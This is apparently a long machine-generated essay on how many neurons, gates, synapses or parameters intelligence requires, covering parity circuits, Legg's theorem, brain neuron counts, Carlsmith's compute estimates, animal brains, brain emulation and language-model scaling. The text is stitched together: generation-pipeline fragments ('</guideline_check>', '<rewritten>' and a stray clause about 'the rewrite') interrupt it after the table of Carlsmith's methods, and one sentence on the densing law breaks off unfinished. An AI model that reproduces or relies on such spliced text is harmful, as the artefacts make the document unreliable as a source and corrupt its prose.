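The number of components also depends on how many layers a signal may pass through. The standard example is parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are on. Suppose the "and" and "or" gates can take any number of inputs, and "not" gates are not counted.

In a circuit with two layers, each "and" gate recognises some input patterns and a final "or" gate combines the results. For parity, every "and" gate has to check all n inputs. If a gate left one out, flipping that input would change the correct answer but not the gate's output. Each gate therefore recognises only one pattern. Half of the 2^n patterns are odd, so the circuit needs 2^(n−1) "and" gates, one for each odd pattern in Culbertson's table.

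With more layers, the designer can split a hundred inputs into ten groups of ten. Computing the parity of one group takes 2^9 = 512 "and" gates and one "or" gate, and an eleventh such circuit computes the parity of the ten results. A still deeper circuit combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one remains, using three gates for each of the 99 pairs.

| Circuit for the parity of 100 inputs | Layers | Gates or neurons |
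|---|---|---|
| One "and" gate for each odd pattern | 2 | 6 × 10^29 |
| Ten groups of ten, then the ten results | 4 | 5,643 |
| Inputs combined two at a time | 14 | 297 |
| Neurons with weighted connections | 2 | 101 |

Going from two layers to four cuts the number of gates by a factor of 10^26, and the next ten layers cut it by a factor of only 19. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that with any fixed number of layers, the number of gates needed for parity grows exponentially with a root of n, the number of inputs. To stay small, a circuit must therefore get deeper as n grows.

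The circuit in the last line of the table is the smallest, even though it has only two layers, because its components are more powerful. It uses neurons that fire when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. The first of 100 neurons fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. An output neuron adds the signals of the odd-numbered neurons, subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, and fires if the total is at least 1. If seven inputs are on, the first seven neurons fire and the total is 4 − 3 = 1. If eight are on, the total is 4 − 4 = 0.

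The size a network needs also depends on its activation function. *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages* (Tang and Townsend, 2026) compares standard activation functions with trainable rational ones, which divide one polynomial by another. A rational network can approximate a standard network to within an error of ε with a size overhead that grows no faster than the cube of log log(1/ε). But some rational networks curve so sharply that a standard network with bounded parameter values needs a size at least proportional to log(1/ε) to approximate them equally well.

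The gap is exponential, but it appears only at very small errors. Ignoring constants, which could move the crossing point a long way, log(1/ε) does not overtake the cube of log log(1/ε) until the error is below about 10^−40, an accuracy no practical network needs. Tang and Townsend also found in experiments that rational networks matched or outperformed standard ones of the same design, which is better evidence of a practical advantage than the theorem.

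### Fewer neurons with longer numbers

The most extreme way to save neurons is to put more information into each parameter. Cheng and her colleagues showed that networks with d + 1 hidden neurons (those between input and output) can approximate any continuous function of d inputs to any accuracy, and that for two or more inputs no smaller number is enough.

Two inputs are enough to show the idea behind the construction. Dividing the range of each input into ten parts makes a grid of 100 cells. Rounding the function's value in each cell to one digit gives 100 digits, which are joined into a single long number. The first neuron rounds the first input to a digit, say 3, and the second rounds the second input, say to 7. Together they give the address 73. The third neuron holds the long number and returns the digit at that address. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with three digits per cell gives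 more accuracy and makes the number three million digits long, but the network still has only three neurons.

Two neurons would be too few. If the first layer has only one neuron, it passes on one weighted sum of the inputs, so the network cannot distinguish two points that have the same sum. If both neurons are in the first layer, the network can only add two functions that each depend on one weighted sum, and many continuous functions do not have that form.

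These neurons are very different from biological or ordinary artificial ones. Their activation function is a lookup device whose steps list the digits of every whole number in turn. Cheng and colleagues tested the construction on functions of two and three inputs, using stored numbers of up to about ten million bits, far beyond the precision of normal computer arithmetic. They state that their results concern what a network can represent, not how to train it.

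They also showed that for functions that can't change faster than a fixed rate, the network must hold a number of bits proportional to ε^(−d), where ε is the error and d is the number of inputs. No design with a fixed number of neurons can do better in the worst case. Shannon's argument applies again, because there are more distinguishable functions of this type than shorter descriptions. With 300 inputs and an error of 0.1, the network has 301 neurons and works as a lookup table, with the whole table stored in one parameter of around 10^300 digits.

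Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, describe the full range between many simple neurons and a few very precise ones. They consider networks with a fixed number of layers, up to N neurons in each layer, and B bits for each parameter. For the hardest functions of a given smoothness β (at most 1), the smallest achievable error is proportional to

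(N²B)^(−β/d).

Two neighbouring layers of N neurons have N² connections between them, so with B bits per parameter, N²B is roughly the total number of bits in the network. The error formula depends only on this total, so it gives the same error for a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and 16-bit parameters as for one with 2,000 neurons per layer and 4-bit parameters. Adding neurons can make up for lower precision even if every parameter is −1, 0 or 1.

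Replacing neurons with more precise parameters without limit requires a special activation function, in this case one that includes an endlessly repeating triangular wave. The usual activation functions in AI don't allow this. With them, the output of a fixed-size network can rise and fall only so many times along a line, however precise its parameters are, so beyond a certain point extra digits of precision do nothing. The number of neurons in an ordinary network therefore has some meaning of its own, but a minimum number is meaningless unless one also specifies what the neurons can do and how precise their parameters are.

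### Legg's theorem

If bits are a better unit than neurons, a useful theorem would state how many bits intelligence requires. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came closest to such a theorem. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he examined how simple a very general learner could be.

Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of binary digits and predicts the next one. It may use unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant.

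The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the digits before it. A program that prints the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short loop, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's complexity were well below n, this sequence would be among those it was supposed to learn. Legg also showed that the bound is nearly exact, since some predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn all the required sequences.

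The theorem rules out a short program that learns everything, but people cannot learn everything either. If a person's predictions follow a computable rule, there is a sequence that the person would predict wrongly at every step, and nobody regards this as a failure of intelligence. The human genome has 6 × 10^9 bits, and a learner with a program of that length must fail to predict some sequence of about the same complexity. The theorem does not settle whether a far shorter program could learn everything people learn.

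The sequences that require a long predictor are also extremely slow to compute. One fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates in fewer than 2^n steps for the nth digit. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, picks the first one whose output matches those digits, and predicts that program's next digit. For the 300th digit, the limit of 2^300 steps is about 10^90. Any process that a physical machine could carry out would take far fewer steps, so a predictor that only had to learn such processes could be very short. But the predictor described here would take far too long to run, and a faster one might have to be longer.

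Legg's bound also doesn't translate directly into a number of neurons or gates. Each gate in a circuit of s gates takes roughly log₂ s bits to specify, so a self-contained circuit with a complexity of n bits needs about n/log₂ n gates. But if the program is stored in external memory, a small processor of fixed size can run a program of any length. The work on precision also shows that a few neurons can hold any number of bits.

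### Specifying the task

Every bound so far is for a specific task, and a small change to the task can change the bound a lot. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares two ways to add. A circuit that adds two n-digit binary numbers needs a number of gates proportional to n. A program for addition has a fixed length and handles numbers of any size, given enough time and memory. The size of the smallest adding machine therefore depends on how long the numbers are and how quickly the answer must arrive. Choi argues that intelligence is likewise always relative to some domain of inputs and outputs.

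For intelligence, the hardest part to specify is which outputs count as correct. Parity and the permanent have one right answer for each input, but a conversation has many acceptable replies at every turn, and each way of choosing among them is a different function. The machine needs to compute only one of these functions, so it needs only as many components as the easiest one requires. A lower bound would have to show that all of them are hard. Some are easy if the standard is too loose. If any grammatical sentence counts as a good reply, a machine can pass by always typing the same sentence, which requires no inputs.

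Von Neumann's two problems, practical size and complete description, are connected because nobody can prove a minimum size for a behaviour without first saying what would count as producing it. Even a complete description might not help much. If someone specified intelligence as a function of a million on-off inputs that a fast program can compute, a lower bound as good as the 2022 record would be only about 3.1 million gates, and the true minimum could be far higher.

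## What brains show

No theorem about networks establishes how many parts are enough for intelligence, but the human brain has enough, at least for parts like its own. To learn whether fewer would be enough, we have to study smaller brains and people who are missing part of their brain.

### Counting the parts

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Von Neumann's estimate of 10^10 was low by a factor of about nine, within the margin he allowed. For years before 2009 the accepted figure was 100 billion, although Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it was not based on any clear measurement.

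The newer figure comes from a method called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers cut a brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly mixed, count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and scale the count up to the full volume. An antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, shows what share of the nuclei came from neurons. A few types of neuron lack the protein, so the method doesn't count them as neurons.

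In 2009 a team led by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported neuron counts for four men aged 50 to 71. The counts ranged from 79 to 95 billion and averaged 86 billion. Goriely calculated that four brains can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion, with 95% confidence. He found one other study of whole brains, from Roberto Lent's group, which counted 62 to 72 billion neurons in five elderly women. The men's brains were heavier and the women were older, but neither fact clearly explains the gap. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defends the usual figure, stressing the difficulty of post-mortem research on human brains, but advises using the figure with caution.

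This dispute matters little for the size of a machine, because 61 billion and 99 billion neurons differ by a factor of only 1.6. The number of synapses is less certain. Nobody can count them all, so researchers count those in small pieces of tissue and scale up to the volume of the whole brain. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015) gives a total of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith 2020) gives a wider range of 10^14 to 10^15, or roughly 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. The brain runs on about 20 watts.

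### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any task that a human brain can do.

His *mechanistic* method adds up the computation needed to imitate the signals between cells. What happens inside a neuron affects behaviour only through the signals it sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. The figures that Byrnes later borrowed, 0.1 to 1 pulses a second at each synapse and 1 to 100 operations per pulse, give 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for 10^11 neurons. He assumes that learning and the brain's many slower chemical signals would not add much more, but admits that learning is a significant source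 of uncertainty.

The *functional* method estimates the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output use at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed, though this may be far more than the job requires. The scaling factor is also uncertain, since the brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether size is measured by neurons, synapses, mass or energy.

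Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. A standard image classifier needs about 10^9 operations per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If matching human recognition takes 100 times as much, and this task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls his inputs to this calculation "very made-up".

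For the *limit* method he used Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits at every operation, so the principle also limits how much arithmetic an ideal computer could do on the same power. A computer might need to do more arithmetic than that to match the brain, because in theory a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits.

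The *communication* method compares how fast signals move in brains and computers. Grace estimated that pulses cross between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections a second in a brain, 1 to 30 times the supercomputer record in 2015. Large supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they can follow per second, so multiplying her estimate by that ratio converts it to FLOP/s. A rougher comparison with a single graphics processor gives a much lower answer. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

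| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, retina, from Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, retina, from artificial networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit (a rough maximum) | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

text's source material, and the rewrite itself needs none.
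</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees an under 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

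He estimates what would suffice, which he distinguishes from the minimum. Someone who knows of only one brick bridge can count its bricks and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough to build one, but can't tell from the count how few a better engineer could use. His figures also leave out memory and the speed of moving data, so they don't address Dettmers's argument, which is about those two things.

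### One neuron as a deep network

The mechanistic estimate depends heavily on how much a single neuron does. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a large type of cell, from a rat's cortex to study this. They fed pulses into its synapses, recorded its output millisecond by millisecond, and trained artificial networks to predict the output from the input. Accurate prediction required a network of five to eight layers, with up to about 1,000 artificial neurons. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose response to a pulse depends on the voltage already present in that part of the cell. Without these receptors in the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

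So a biological neuron is not equivalent to an artificial neuron, let alone a McCulloch–Pitts switch. At 1,000 artificial neurons per biological neuron, matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take nearly 10^14 artificial ones. Carlsmith notes that using a network of this kind to model every neuron could require about 10^21 FLOP/s in total, a million times his central estimate.

That total is almost certainly too high. Most human neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and these cells have only a handful of inputs each. A deep network is also an inefficient way to copy a neuron. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with a more suitable design that has fewer than 10,000 parameters, or under ten for each of the cell's synapses. A brain also may not need millisecond accuracy from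 every cell to think as it does. However, both networks copied a simulated neuron, and a living one could be more complicated. The result is a good reason to count synapses rather than neurons when comparing brains with artificial networks, but it doesn't show that a machine needs 1,000 units for every neuron.

### Elephants, whales and crows

Elephants have more neurons than people but do not outthink them, so intelligence does not depend only on the total number of neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because the elephant has a trunk to control. Its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that mammals use for perception, planning and (in humans) language, held only 5.6 billion neurons.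 A human cortex has less than half the mass but holds 16.3 billion.

Herculano-Houzel had proposed that intelligence tracks the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. The elephant does not fit that proposal, and she and her colleagues concluded that only the number in the cortex matters. The change is reasonable, but it was made to fit the elephant, so it needs testing on another animal.

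Earlier researchers reported about 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale and more than 37 billion in the pilot whale, which would be over twice as many as a human has. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, found only 3.2 billion in a minke whale, close to the 2.9 billion they expect for a brain of its mass. They attribute the earlier minke figure to sparse sampling, because the researchers had examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. This explanation is plausible, since the two methods agree fairly well on the other cells in the cortex, which are far more numerous and so easier to sample. Still, the new count comes from one whale, its authors include Herculano-Houzel, and their figure of 3 billion for the pilot whale is a prediction.

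In place of a layered cortex, birds have a forebrain region called the pallium, whose neurons are very densely packed in some species. According to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), the brains of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, contain on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (2022), Ströckens, Neves and colleagues compared two kinds of crow and the rook with the ostrich, which has the largest brain of any bird but is not known for cleverness. The ostrich's forebrain weighs about three times as much, yet the crows and rooks had at least as many neurons in the pallium. They had about twice as many in the areas that combine information rather than receive it from the senses.

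The table lists the number of neurons in the cortex, or in the pallium for birds. The bird figures in both columns are twice the figures for one side of the brain.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
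| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |
| Rook | 5 g (forebrain only) | 0.8 billion |
| Ostrich | 16 g (forebrain only) | 0.4 billion |

The number of cortical neurons clearly predicts ability better than brain mass does, and humans rank first by that count. It predicts less well among other animals. Crows use tools, plan ahead and control their impulses about as well as monkeys with at least twice as many neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that four-month-old ravens performed much like adult great apes in tests of quantity, cause and effect, and social learning. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, roughly a fifth as many as a chimpanzee has in its cortex. Either such tests miss what the chimpanzee's additional neurons contribute, or each neuron contributes more in birds.

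Differences between people make the rule even less precise. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex with average counts from 10 to 21 billion neurons. In each study, the highest count was at least about twice the lowest. Nobody knows how much of that spread is measurement error.

### What a honeybee can learn

A honeybee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre. *Arthropod spatial cognition* estimates that it contains about 810,000 neurons, while *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives 960,000. A human has about 100,000 times as many.

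Bees can nevertheless learn rules that sound abstract. In a 2019 experiment by Scarlett Howard and colleagues, a bee flew into a Y-shaped maze and saw a group of one to five shapes. If the shapes were blue, the sugar water was at the picture with one more shape, and if they were yellow, it was at the picture with one fewer. After 100 trials, the bees chose correctly 60% to 75% of the time when tested on a number they had not trained on, where guessing would give 50%. *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* describes this as simple arithmetic but does not claim that bees can add larger numbers or multiply.

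Other bees have learned to pick whichever target matches a sample they have just seen. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* explains that the important part of such an experiment is the transfer test, which uses objects the bee never saw in training. Bees that learned the rule with colours could apply it to patterns of stripes, so they had not simply memorised which colours brought sugar.

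The circuits behind such feats may be far smaller than the bee's brain. *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons to Estimate Numerosity* describes a four-unit model that can tell a larger number of items from a smaller one. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* mentions a later single-neuron model that did about as well as real bees. These models can be so small because the bee flies past the items one by one instead of taking in the whole picture at once. Each item produces a signal, and the circuit only has to add the signals up.

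The four-neuron model of counting starts from signals that a visual system has already produced, so four neurons are not enough to both see and count. A honeybee has some 430,000 neurons in the parts of its brain that process vision. The bee experiments support the view that a few components are enough for a single ability, even one that people once considered uniquely human. They are weak evidence about general intelligence, because nothing suggests that combining such tricks would produce the human range of abilities.

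### People with missing brain tissue

People who lack part of the brain provide a more direct test of how many neurons a human mind needs. Losing the cerebellum removes the most neurons, because it holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion. In 2014 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had been born without one. She had not walked until she was seven, and she had an unsteady gait, slightly slurred speech and a mild intellectual impairment, but she was married and had a daughter. If the rest of her brain was normal, she had about 17 billion neurons, a fifth of the usual number.

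The cortex matters more for thinking, and some people live with half of it. Surgeons occasionally remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had this operation as children. All six had good language skills, and their remaining hemisphere contained the same networks as in other people. Half a human cortex has about 8 billion neurons, close to the number that Avelino-de-Souza and her colleagues predict for an orangutan's cortex. Orangutans don't talk, so the number of neurons in the human cortex cannot by itself explain what people can do.

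Kliemann's six patients functioned unusually well, while many others who have the operation have lasting intellectual disabilities. The surgeon removes a hemisphere that was already damaged and may have been contributing little. A young brain can also move functions such as language to the other side, but an adult who loses the left hemisphere usually loses most speech. Even patients who do well typically have a weak hand and cannot see half of their visual field.

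Some striking stories concern people with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the brain. In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a French civil servant, a married father of two with an IQ of 75, whose skull was mostly filled with fluid. The British paediatrician John Lorber had earlier described a student with an IQ of 126, a first-class degree in mathematics and "virtually no brain". But fluid that builds up slowly compresses brain tissue as well as destroying it, so the amount of space the tissue takes up on a scan doesn't show how many neurons are left. Nobody counted the neurons in either man, and Lorber never published a full account of his student.

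People can live fairly ordinary lives without a cerebellum, or with half a cortex if they lose the other half early enough. These cases don't show that a tenth of the usual cortical neurons would be enough.

### Copying a brain in software

The most literal way to use the brain as a design is emulation, a program that reproduces a brain's wiring and activity. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, as of 2026 an emulation would need a map of every connection between neurons, mathematical models of how the neurons respond, and recordings of living neurons to set the numbers in those models. It would also have to include hormones, some cells that are not neurons, and the way connections change with experience.

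Schons estimates that simulating a human brain, even with the simplest possible model of each neuron, would take about 20,000 graphics processors, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and around 10^19 FLOP/s. Most of the processors would be idle most of the time, waiting for data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 processors, at 1/120 of normal speed. They gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, and had to guess the connections from a scan a million times too coarse to show single cells.

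Recording and mapping brains are bigger obstacles to emulating them than computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, few enough for a 1980s computer chip to handle, and scientists published a map of its wiring in 1986, but nobody has a complete emulation of it. The best recordings last only a few minutes and capture about half of the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in freely moving ones. In mammals, the best methods can follow about a million neurons at once. Checking the computer-traced wiring of one mouse neuron by hand costs about $1,000, and at that price a human brain would cost $86 trillion. New software cuts the labour by a factor of about 80. Schons optimistically estimates that a first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but he allows that it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years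 longer.

A working brain emulation would set an upper limit on how much a machine needs. As Byrnes argued, a machine that only has to do the same tasks as a brain need not simulate neurons. This helps to explain why Schons's figure is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The limit could still rise, because nobody knows how much detail a working copy requires. If a neuron's behaviour turns out to depend on hundreds of kinds of molecules, a possibility that Schons raises, 20,000 processors would not be enough to run an emulation.

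## What trained models show

Trained networks provide evidence that brains cannot. Anyone with a network's file can count its parameters exactly, and researchers can train one design at many sizes and compare the results. Like a brain, a working network shows that its size is enough, not that a network must be that large. Comparing networks from different years shows how fast the sufficient size is changing.

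### The largest models

By December 2026 the best models had overtaken most human experts on many problems whose answers are easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model, released that September, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out.

The companies behind these models don't publish parameter counts, so exact figures are available only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion in January 2025. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared 93 open-weight models, the largest of which had 1.6 trillion parameters. That is 0.16% to 1.6% of the number of synapses in a human brain.

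Outsiders usually estimate the size of a closed model from its speed and price, which also depend on the hardware and on how the company runs it. Li instead used a memory test of 1,311 questions about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of an obscure museum or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Among open models, the share of correct answers rises linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so a closed model's score gives a rough idea of its size. When Li predicted the size of each open model from all the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three.

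By this method, several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open one. But an estimate of 2 trillion parameters represents a range of roughly 0.7 to 6 trillion, and the method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer.

### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token it produced. Many of the largest recent models instead use a design called a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many separate blocks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The rest stay idle for that token.

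DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, all of which have to be in memory, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token. A network performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so R1 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. GPT-3 needed 3.5 × 10^11, nearly five times as many, although it had far fewer parameters in total and was far less capable.

For facts, the total parameter count matters more than the active count. Among the mixture-of-experts models in his sample, Li found that the total explained 67% of the variation in scores and the active count only 41%, as one would expect if each expert stores different facts. The total is therefore the better figure to compare with Byrnes's estimate of what an adult has learned, and the active count is the better one to compare with Carlsmith's figures for the brain's computation.

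### What ten times as many parameters buys

Cotra's forecast relied on scaling laws for language models, which predict a model's loss. Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text, then averaging over the text. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that when there is plenty of text and training time, a language model's loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Since 10^(−0.076) is 0.84, multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the loss by 16%. They advised developers to use most extra computation for larger models rather than for more text.

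In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that this advice was wrong. Parameters and text should grow in proportion. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but had seen only 300 billion tokens. Both took about the same amount of computation to train. Their fitted formula is

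L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for what no model could predict, the next term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little text. The table applies the formula to 15 trillion tokens, the amount that Meta used for Llama 3. The last column converts the loss back into a probability (a geometric mean over all tokens).

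| Parameters | Penalty for size | Loss | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 1.85 | 15.8% |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 1.81 | 16.4% |

Each tenfold increase in parameters removes 54% of the remaining loss due to limited size, so going from 100 billion to a trillion parameters lowers the total loss by only about 2%. Even infinitely many parameters would raise the last column only to 17.0%. The bottom two rows are extrapolations, because Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to models with at most 16 billion parameters.

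A 2% gain averaged over ordinary text understates how useful large models are, because most tokens are either easy for every model or unpredictable for all of them. Rare facts and difficult steps of reasoning make up a small share. On Li's factual questions, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15 percentage points, from models with millions of parameters to those with more than a trillion.

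The formula contains nothing like Good's "critical size", because the loss falls smoothly. Scores on particular tests come closer to what he expected. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained small models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters, and found that most such models do no better than guessing on standard tests of reasoning and programming. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the relation between loss and score. As the loss falls, the score barely changes at first, then rises steeply, then levels off. A test can therefore have a rough critical size, but that size depends on how developers train their models and has been falling.

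### The same scores with fewer parameters

Xiao and colleagues measured how fast the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance is falling. They estimated how many parameters one of their own reference models would need to match a given model's score, then divided this "effective" size by the model's actual size to get its capability density. A model with a density of 2 does as well as a reference model twice its size. Among 29 open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, roughly matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier.

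If that rate continued, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall a thousandfold in under three years. A trillion-parameter model would then have an equal about the size of Karpathy's cognitive core. I'd be wary of this extrapolation

Part of the gain in density came from longer training rather than better use of each parameter. The reference models' effective size assumes one trillion training tokens, and developers now train small models on far more. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. By DeepMind's formula, this alone should make it as good as a model with about 80 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens, which is a tenfold gain in density. Nobody can repeat that gain without another huge increase in training text.

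Later progress also looks slower. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on a popular test of general knowledge. That is a tenfold saving in three years, whereas doubling every three and a half months would give more than a thousandfold. One example can't settle the true rate, but even a tenfold saving undermines any fixed estimate of how many parameters a task requires.

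Developers can also shrink a model after training it. In pruning they delete some of its parameters, and in distillation they train a small model to imitate a large one. Xiao and colleagues found that both usually lower the density, so a model cut to half its size typically loses more than half of its effective size. Distillation can still be the best way to give a small model a particular skill. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, a larger model, and it solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition. The same starting model reached 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

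A model can also make up for small size by working longer, since it uses the same parameters again for every token. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, measured this on an edited version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with 873 million parameters. The model solved 6.7% of the 500 competition math problems in MATH-500 when it had to finish within about 4,000 tokens, 27.5% within 16,000 and 52.1% within 32,000. Its answers averaged 22,000 tokens, which takes roughly as much computation as a 220-token answer from a model a hundred times as large. However, longer reasoning cannot recover a fact that the network never stored.

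### How many parameters facts need

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on invented facts so that they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. They found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. John Morris and colleagues later estimated 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, so most of those bits don't hold facts.

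These figures give a minimum size for a network that must store a body of facts internally. A founding year, for instance, is one of about 500 plausible years, so it carries about 9 bits and takes between 2 and 5 parameters to store. The table converts larger amounts of information into parameters in the same way, using Turing's and Byrnes's estimates.

| What the network stores | Bits | Parameters, at 4 to 2 bits each |
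|---|---|---|
| A million founding years | 9 × 10^6 | 2 to 5 million |
| Turing's figure for the imitation game | 10^9 | 250 to 500 million |
| Turing's figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 2 × 10^9 | 500 million to 1 billion |
| Byrnes's revised limit for an adult's learning | 8 × 10^11 | 200 to 400 billion |

The largest open models have several times as many parameters as the last row requires. But they store far more facts than any person knows, in many languages and subjects, so their size is poor evidence of how large one mind must be.

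These minimums assume ideal training, in which the network is trained on each fact many times, and they leave out grammar and reasoning. Landymore (2026), in *We’ve Found the Only Good AI Chatbot*, describes a chatbot with 367,000 parameters that fits on a floppy disk and was trained on 3,500 facts. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, it has room for 210 to 420 bits per fact, which should be plenty. It correctly answers that whales are mammals, but it gives 17 times 23 as 96 and names "Antarce Newton" as the king of France. Its maker used large models, two versions of Claude, to write and train even this specialised toy.

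Better methods have done little to reduce the number of parameters a model needs to store facts. If the densing law applied to facts, scores on Li's questions would rise by 1.3 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open models, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Slow progress is still possible, since at the upper end of Li's range the number of parameters needed for a given score would halve about every 14 months. But the number needed for reasoning and general skills has clearly fallen much faster than the number needed for factual knowledge. This favours designs like Karpathy's, which keep the facts outside the network.

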